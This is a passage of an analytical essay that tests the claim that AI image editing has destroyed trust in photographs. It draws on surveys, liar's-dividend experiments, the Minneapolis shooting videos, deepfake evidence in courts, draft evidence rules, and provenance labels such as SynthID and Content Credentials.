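People can become more aware of fakes without rejecting real pictures. Earlier training courses often made people more likely to reject them. One course improved people's detection of AI-made faces by nearly 20 percentage points but made them 5 points worse at recognizing real ones. Kamali and colleagues gave their analysts a 30-minute lesson with 50 AI-made images and seven real ones. The real ones contained ordinary flaws, such as marks left by file compression, to teach analysts that a flaw doesn't prove a picture is AI-made. After the lesson, the analysts' accuracy on real photographs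 was 14.2 points higher. Only 32 people took part, so the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to 28 points, but the result suggests that teaching can reduce false suspicion of real photographs.

### What people say about their own trust

*9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a Malwarebytes survey of 1,500 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The share who said they could no longer tell real content from AI-generated content rose from 66% in 2025 to 85% in 2026. Malwarebytes sells security software and benefits from such worries. Even at face value, the rise shows that people have lost confidence in their own judgement, and someone who can't tell the difference may still assume a photograph is real.

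AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) addresses Jeong's question more directly. In July and August 2026, it asked 1,036 American adults how likely they were to consider information factual if they had seen a photograph or video of it. Of these, 29% said extremely or very likely, 44% moderately likely and 26% not likely. Without an earlier figure for the same question, nobody can say how far trust has fallen, but most people evidently did not disbelieve photographs and videos by default.

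The same poll complicates the argument that trust now rests on the source. Only 17% said they were extremely or very likely to consider information factual because the media had verified it, and 19% because federal agencies had. Despite their worries about AI, Americans put more weight on having seen a picture than on the media's verification.

In a CNET survey reported by O'Rourke (2026) in *Can You Identify AI Content?*, 72% of American social media users said they took steps to check whether images or videos were genuine. Most of those who checked relied on visual cues, and only 25% of all users searched for the picture elsewhere. A YouGov survey in August 2025 asked about AI-made pictures and videos that appeared to show Donald Trump. According to beSpacific's *Nearly Half of Americans in 2025 Believed False Claims*, 35% of Americans believed they were authentic and 38% were unsure. About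 27% therefore rejected them, far fewer than one would expect if people presumed pictures to be fake.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, nevertheless wants users to assume that "not everything they see is real", in TechSpot's words. He made the argument in a 20-slide post on 31 December 2025, according to *Instagram must change quickly as AI content blurs reality, warns Adam Mosseri*. In a passage quoted by TechSpot, he wrote that for most of his life he "could safely assume photographs or videos were largely accurate captures" of real moments.

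Mosseri's statement supports only a partial loss of trust, which falls short of Jeong's forecast. Someone can accept that not everything is real and still believe most of what they see. Mosseri was also telling users how they would have to adapt, and he did not measure how many already had. His statement is therefore better evidence of what a large platform now expects of its users than of what they believe.

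### Calling a real recording fake

The liar's dividend works only if people are willing to doubt a real recording. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw real scandals involving four politicians, each followed by a denial. In some denials, the politician said there was so much misinformation that nobody could be sure what was true. In others, the politician accused opponents of a smear, much as Trump did over the Harris crowd.

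About 11,800 participants read about the scandal and about 3,500 watched a video of it. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) wrote in an article for the Brookings Institution that a false denial reduced opposition to the politician from 44% to between 32% and 34% after a written report, but made no significant difference after a video. The denials did not lower people's general trust in the media.

This evidence suggests that a denial alone was not enough to make people disbelieve a video. But the paper came out in February 2024, six months before the Pixel 9 went on sale, and the three researchers suggested that the result might change as people learned more about deepfakes. They had also used well-known scandals, and participants found half of the videos somewhat familiar, which may have made a denial harder to believe.

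Early in 2024, Grohmann and colleagues showed 182 people in Germany an unfamiliar but genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring their speech. They asked participants to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the deepfake claim rated one politician's leadership at 4.39, compared with 2.97 among those who read the apology. For the other politician, the scores were 4.07 and 3.01.

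The false claim clearly helped the politician, but by the researchers' own analysis, only about a sixth of the effect came from a stronger belief that the video was manipulated. An apology confirms the accusation, so it probably hurt the politician in other ways. Schiff and colleagues had compared denials of video with silence rather than an apology, which is a harder test for the liar.

A less prominent result from the German study may matter more for Jeong's forecast. The researchers also asked participants whether the clip was technically manipulated, on a scale from 1 (no) through 4 (undecided) to 7 (yes). Participants who had just read an apology from one of the politicians gave an average of 4.09, so on average they were undecided about a genuine video even after the man in it had apparently admitted that it was real. Most of them were students, and the researchers had just given them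 a definition of deepfakes, so the figure probably overstates everyday doubt, but it still fits a partial loss of trust better than no change.

Cases from the war in Sudan show that whether people believe a denial depends heavily on who makes it and what they are denying. In 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that an authentic leaked recording of him was AI-generated. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2026) examined 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement and found that 91.4% distrusted it. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet produce the recording's insider jokes and local slang, while others thought Ardol was dishonest. The first reason grows weaker as the technology improves.

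Doubt was much more common in the case of Hemedti, who leads the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. After false reports of his death, 47.4% of 378 people who had seen video of him distrusted it or were unsure. Mohamed attributes both reactions mainly to what people already believed. That resembles the less reasonable kind of disbelief Jeong described, but it is selective. Someone who rejects unwelcome recordings while accepting welcome ones does not disbelieve recordings by default.

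### The killing of Renee Good

Jeong worried most that people would stop believing videos of police violence. On 7 January 2026, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old mother of three, in her car in Minneapolis. The Intercept (2026) reported that Noem, the Homeland Security secretary, said Good had tried to run an officer over and called it "an act of domestic terrorism". Trump claimed she "ran over" the agent.

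Bystanders filmed the shooting from several places. Star Tribune's *Bystander videos contradict Trump claim that Good 'ran over' ICE agent* describes one video in which the car's front wheels point away from the agent as Good drives forward. The agent appears to step back, three shots are heard, and he stays on his feet and walks. Another video shows the shooting from down the street. Anyone could compare Trump's claim with these videos, and protests followed in several cities.

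The administration did not withdraw its account. But *Politicians Reach Different Conclusions on Minnesota Shooting Video* (FactCheck.org, 2026) describes the two sides as arguing about what the footage meant. One saw an agent "recklessly using power" and the other saw "defensive shots". According to Fortune (2026), Homeland Security reposted a 47-second video filmed from the agent's position, which the conservative site Alpha News had published. The government would have had little reason to share the video if it expected people to dismiss recordings.

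This case gives no sign that people have stopped accepting real footage. It also doesn't show that video settles disputes, since each side took the same few seconds as support for its own account. Conditions favoured belief in the footage, because several cameras recorded the event and it drew a great deal of attention. If a single bystander had filmed it on an empty street, there would have been no second angle to help rebut a claim that the video was fake.

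AI pictures also spread, mostly adding false details to an event that nobody doubted. The agent wore a mask, so users of X asked Grok, the site's chatbot, to "unmask" him, and the invented face circulated within hours. Hany Farid told NPR (2026) that such tools tend to "hallucinate facial details", which makes the result useless for identifying anyone. Goldin (2026), a fact-checker at the Associated Press, found other photographs wrongly identified as Good.

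Fact-checkers used genuine recordings to expose the fakes. In *Overhead Still Image Of ICE Agent Opening Fire On Renee Good*, Malashenko (2026) compared a viral picture, supposedly showing the shooting from overhead, with eyewitness videos and found that the details did not match. She also traced it to an account that labelled itself a parody and later said that AI had made the image. Her method assumes that the eyewitness videos are reliable, which is nearly the opposite of presuming that every picture is fake.

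A picture from a second shooting shows how AI could undermine trust in real evidence. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis later that month, someone used AI to sharpen a still from a genuine video. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) found that in the new version an agent's head and hands were missing and a leg had merged with a gun on the ground. The person who sharpened it may only have wanted a clearer view, but a viewer who notices the missing head has reason to distrust the picture and may also distrust the genuine video it came from.

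### Footage from a war

Fact-checkers could expose the Minneapolis fakes quickly because they had several real recordings of the same street. There are often fewer recordings of an event in a war. AI images were also an issue in the 2026 war with Iran. A Pew Research Center news briefing on the war noted that the Pentagon had barred photographers from its press briefings about it, which removed one source of professional pictures.

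An editor who receives a clip of a missile strike can check it as Malashenko did, by looking for the account that first posted it and for other recordings of the place. If the clip came from the only witness, the editor won't find other recordings, and having many fakes to check leaves less time to trace the account. A careful newsroom will then leave the clip out, even if its editors suspect it is real. Such newsrooms already require proof that footage is real before they publish it, so fakes can keep real footage from the public without changing what the public assumes about photographs.

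## Photographs as proof in courts and everyday claims, and what labels add

An editor who doubts a clip can leave it out, but a rental company or a judge has to decide for one side or the other. When nobody can tell whether a photograph is genuine, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Jeong expected it to fall on the person showing the picture.

### A damage claim, and the insurers' answer

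In 2025 a London-based academic left a long-term rental in New York early because she did not feel safe in the area. PetaPixel's *Airbnb Host Allegedly Edited Images to Make False Damages Claim Against Guest* (2025) reports that the host told Airbnb she had caused more than $16,000 of damage, and sent photographs as proof. She denied it, and discrepancies in the pictures led her to believe he had manipulated them.

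She pointed out the discrepancies to Airbnb and offered a witness to the state of the apartment. According to Vice's *Airbnb Host Accused of Using AI to Fake 16k in Damage*, none of this helped until The Guardian started asking questions. Five days later Airbnb refunded her $670, then $1,140, and finally offered back the roughly $5,700 she had paid for the stay. It also warned the host that it could remove him if there was another incident. The Guardian's *Airbnb guest says images were altered in false £12,000 damage claim* (2025) reports that the company apologised and began an internal review of how it had handled the case.

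The manipulation is the guest's allegation, and one case reported in a newspaper cannot show how common such claims are. But Airbnb's response runs against Jeong's forecast. She worried that a company would dismiss an honest customer's real photograph. Airbnb still trusted photographs by default, and the guest suffered because she had to disprove them.

Insurers have moved closer to what Jeong predicted. Farid told WBUR in January 2025 that they were starting to require apps that authenticate a photograph when it is taken. Insurers can require this because they control the claims process. An ordinary photograph is then no longer enough to prove a claim, even from an honest customer, though the insurer offers a way to meet the new requirement.

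The app is useful when the evidence can still be photographed, as with a dented bumper. It doesn't help a diner who photographed a cockroach and then threw the food away, or a tenant whose ceiling has since dried. An insurer also can't use it to determine whether the dent is older than the policy.

### How a photograph becomes evidence

Courts have less control, because the parties bring whatever voicemail or photograph they have. In the United States, the person offering a photograph has always had the first burden of proof, though a light one. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, they must produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the picture is what they say it is. Usually a witness who knows the scene testifies that the photograph shows it. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the photograph authentic, and the jury then makes that finding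 or rejects it.

Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The main alternative requires the person offering the picture to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not genuine. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a video is real. Under the low standard, she should still admit it if a reasonable juror could find it genuine, but under the higher one she must keep it out. For courts, Jeong's forecast implies that judges will start to demand more than the low standard, even when nobody has given them a particular reason to doubt the picture.

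Farid told WBUR that "every piece of evidence" was now suspect. The Iowa Supreme Court took a different view in *State v. Amyda* on 9 October 2026. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) summarises the case. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never found the device that recorded it, so nobody could trace the file's history, and no witness to the abuse testified. The defendant argued that the prosecution therefore could not authenticate the video, and that AI can now produce convincing fabrications.

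The court upheld his conviction. The woman had recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and the distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the court held that such circumstantial evidence was enough. His lawyer had pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered nothing to suggest that anyone had altered this video. The court acknowledged the growing risk from AI but held that speculation did not raise a genuine question about the recording. The defence had tried to use the liar's dividend, and it failed at every level of the Iowa courts.

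But recognition is weaker proof than it used to be. A forger who had photographs of the room and the tattoo could reproduce both, and the federal committee warns in its draft notes that a knowledgeable witness may sincerely mistake a deepfake for the real thing. Nobody in *Amyda* offered evidence that such a forger existed, though a defendant who was the victim of one might struggle to find any.

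### The fakes that courts caught

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a civil case in California, the plaintiffs asked in March 2025 for judgment without a trial and attached videos and pictures as evidence. Two of the videos appeared to show a woman named Geri Haas testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared them with a third video that she believed was a real recording of Haas. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes her findings. She found that the figures in the first two videos spoke in a monotone, did not pause where a person would, and moved their mouths out of time with the words, and that the footage looped.

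Another exhibit, a still from a Ring doorbell camera, was closer to a Reimagine edit. The judge concluded that someone had stitched a man into it, because he was in colour and the background was in black and white. When one plaintiff tried to shift the blame for a video to Haas, the judge noted that the file's metadata listed the camera as an iPhone 6 Plus, a phone far too old to run Apple's AI features. She added "assuming the veracity of the metadata", since anyone can rewrite it.

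In September 2025 the judge ended the case to punish the plaintiffs for intentionally submitting false evidence, but declined to refer them for prosecution. She also suspected other exhibits, but wrote that she lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* notes that the plaintiffs were representing themselves, so no lawyer had vetted the material.

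The case shows that an attentive judge can catch a bad fake. Heaton, Cleary and Navin (2026) argue in *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts* that the judge caught this one only because its makers used obsolete technology. The fake showed a man in colour on a black-and-white street, the sort of mismatch that Reimagine avoids.

Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* describes a more worrying federal case in Texas, in which a confidential informant gave prosecutors false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government dropped the case against that person without explanation, and the fabrication came to light only when the informant was due to be sentenced.

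### How often anyone objects, and how well anyone can judge

Such cases are rare, or at least rarely visible. The Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, surveyed federal judges about 2024 and 2025 and received 931 replies. According to Esquire Solutions, only 15 of those judges had ever seen a party challenge audio or video as a deepfake, and two-thirds of the 15 had seen it once.

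The survey leaves out fakes that nobody challenges, so it is poor evidence of how many fakes reach court. It is much better evidence of suspicion, because lawyers would object constantly if they presumed recordings were false or thought that judges and juries did. However, disputes between landlords and tenants mostly go to state courts, where the sums are smaller and many people have no lawyer.

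In Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025), Farid suggested that lawyers could claim someone had tampered with genuine police body-camera footage, and that this might work in places where people distrust the police. Jeong feared that such doubt would protect officers from bystanders' videos, but it could equally discredit the officers' own footage.

If more parties do object, judges and jurors will not be much help in detecting fakes. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to sort 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text into authentic and AI-generated. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reports that participants did no better than chance on images and audio, and worse than chance on video and text. Legal training made no difference, and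 people were most confident about the kind of material they judged worst.

Participants too readily accepted fake images and audio as genuine, and too readily dismissed genuine video and text as fabricated. The result for photographs is the opposite of what Jeong forecast, though the suspicion she forecast did appear for video, Rini's backstop. Tests like this invite suspicion, but the same instructions produced none towards photographs.

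### Two rules, neither in force

The federal committee has spent three years on AI and treated it as two separate problems. Proposed Rule 707 covers evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a program's opinion that two artworks are similar, and would hold that evidence to the standards that apply to a human expert. The rule would not cover an edited photograph that its owner passes off as real, because the owner denies that AI was involved.

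The committee has drafted Rule 901(c) to address the second problem, the disguised fake. A party who calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Only then would the other side have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would keep the second step but make the first easier. The table compares both proposals with the current rule and with what Jeong's default would mean if a court adopted it.

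| | What the person disputing the picture must show | What the person offering it must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901(a), in force | Nothing | Enough for a reasonable jury to find it genuine |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Enough for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated it | That it is more likely than not genuine |
| Wang, Cerrone and Sevier | A specific reason to believe that AI made or materially altered it | That it is more likely than not genuine |
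| Jeong's forecast, as a rule | Nothing | That it is genuine |

The draft would raise the burden on the person with the photograph, as Jeong predicted, but only after the other side had offered some evidence that it was fake. Of the 914 judges in the survey who had not met a deepfake challenge, 82% said they would demand a similar initial showing before looking into one. Many would accept modest evidence such as an affidavit, which matters to someone like the Airbnb guest, who could swear that the damage was never there but could hardly afford a forensic examiner.

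The committee's notes also cover the general argument that nobody can believe anything they see. Judges can exclude evidence offered only to make that point, as one did when a defendant wanted to show how easy it is to fake a text message. They can also stop lawyers from alleging fakery without grounds. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a judge reversed a judgment for the defendant after its lawyer told the jury without basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Jurors can still doubt what they see without a lawyer suggesting it.

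At its May 2026 meeting, the committee decided not to send either proposal for public comment. It concluded that an amendment on deepfakes was not warranted for now, citing the survey and the small number of cases. It chose to keep refining the draft in case it was needed. Rule 707 also needs more study, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that it could not take effect for more than three years.

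Even AI companies have added to the pressure on courts to act. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI and Meta both warned that deepfakes could become a problem for American courts. Yet Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the rulemaking effort. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn argued in 2020 that courts already had sufficient tools for deepfakes, and Starling Lab (2026) reports that she still thinks so. *Amyda* supports her view on false claims that evidence is fake, but the Texas indictment is a reason to doubt that courts can handle fakes that nobody notices.

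### What a label can prove

Kolakowski ran out of time and money, and most people in a dispute have less of both than a court. A label that stayed with a picture and recorded its origin would cost far less than hiring an expert. Three kinds of label are in use, and each proves something different.

The simplest label is the metadata note that Google relied on when the Pixel 9 came out, which is easy to delete and just as easy to forge. A note saying that AI edited a photograph is probably true, because few people would add one to a photograph that AI hadn't edited, but a missing note is very weak evidence that AI wasn't used.

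Google's SynthID marks the picture itself by changing the values of many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching detector can recognise. Because the pattern is in the pixels, it can survive a screenshot. The original labelling of Reimagine edits was weak because it lacked SynthID, which Google added in 2025. A detected mark is good evidence that Google's AI worked on the picture. But heavy reprocessing can damage the pattern, and a small edit, such as an added cockroach, leaves few altered pixels to carry it. SynthID also doesn't help with fakes made by tools that don't use it.

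Content Credentials are meant to show that a photograph is genuine. When the camera takes a picture, it computes a short code, called a hash, from the image data and signs it with a secret key stored in the device. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check it against the signature. If someone has changed even one pixel, the two no longer match. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so the file carries a history. Google, which made the editor that alarmed Jeong, released the Pixel 10 in 2025 with a camera that signs the photographs it takes.

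A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since a particular device or program signed it, but not that the scene was genuine. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged accident, or of a fake displayed on a good screen. The signed record is usually stored in the file with the other metadata, so it disappears in the same ways.

Most people never receive the original file. Some platforms, including Google's own, strip metadata on upload and withhold it from viewers, though Farid told WBUR that they keep it on their servers. The programme noted Instagram as a possible exception because it shows an "AI info" label, though Instagram concedes that some AI content lacks the information needed to identify it. When the host asked whether Google would put a visible mark on edited pictures, Reynolds said he preferred standard metadata to an "awkward watermark". That leaves platforms to decide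 whether to display labels, and Google cannot make its competitors show them.

### Labels by law, and photographs without them

Legislators have begun to require labels that companies had left optional. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, obliges providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the picture. The Act also requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it, unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity. A tenant who fakes a photo of a leak would therefore be breaking other laws, but not this Act.

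California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, sets the same starting date for large AI providers, which must put a hidden disclosure in images they generate or alter and offer a free tool for detecting it. The amendment requires large platforms to show users the provenance information in a file by January 2027 and forbids them from knowingly stripping it where keeping it is technically feasible, which directly addresses Farid's complaint. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer owners a way to embed this information when they take a photo.

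In Techdirt's *deepfakes* archive, Mike Masnick argues that the European rules target a threat that never really materialised and burden people who use AI properly. He mainly objects to watermarks in text, which may embarrass someone who only wanted help with their prose. This objection is less forceful for photographs, since a person with an innocent edit loses little by admitting it. But with photographs too, marks catch the people who don't try to avoid them.

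The earlier landlord example shows how much that matters. With 90 genuine photos and 40 fakes in his inbox, he should be 69% sure that any one of them is genuine. If half of the fakes carry a mark he can read, he can discard those 20 and be 82% sure of each remaining photo. If every forger uses a tool that leaves no mark, the landlord can still be only 69% sure. And if he wrongly assumes that the law has made all fakes carry marks, he will trust every unmarked photo completely.

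Signed photographs avoid this problem, because he could refuse anything unsigned. Starling Lab's *The Post-Photographic Age Is Here. What Does That Mean for Trust?* (2026) argues for moving toward a cryptographic record of who took each picture, when and where. It calls the old assumption that photographs are evidence "now obsolete". That goes too far, because the Iowa Supreme Court has just upheld a conviction based partly on a video with no such record.

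If landlords, insurers and courts came to expect signed photographs, they would bring about the change that Jeong feared. A tenant with an older phone would have to explain why her genuine picture was unsigned, even though someone with a newer phone could get a signature on a fake by photographing it on a screen. A bystander filming the police might have a camera that signs its files but also good reason not to attach a name and location to them.
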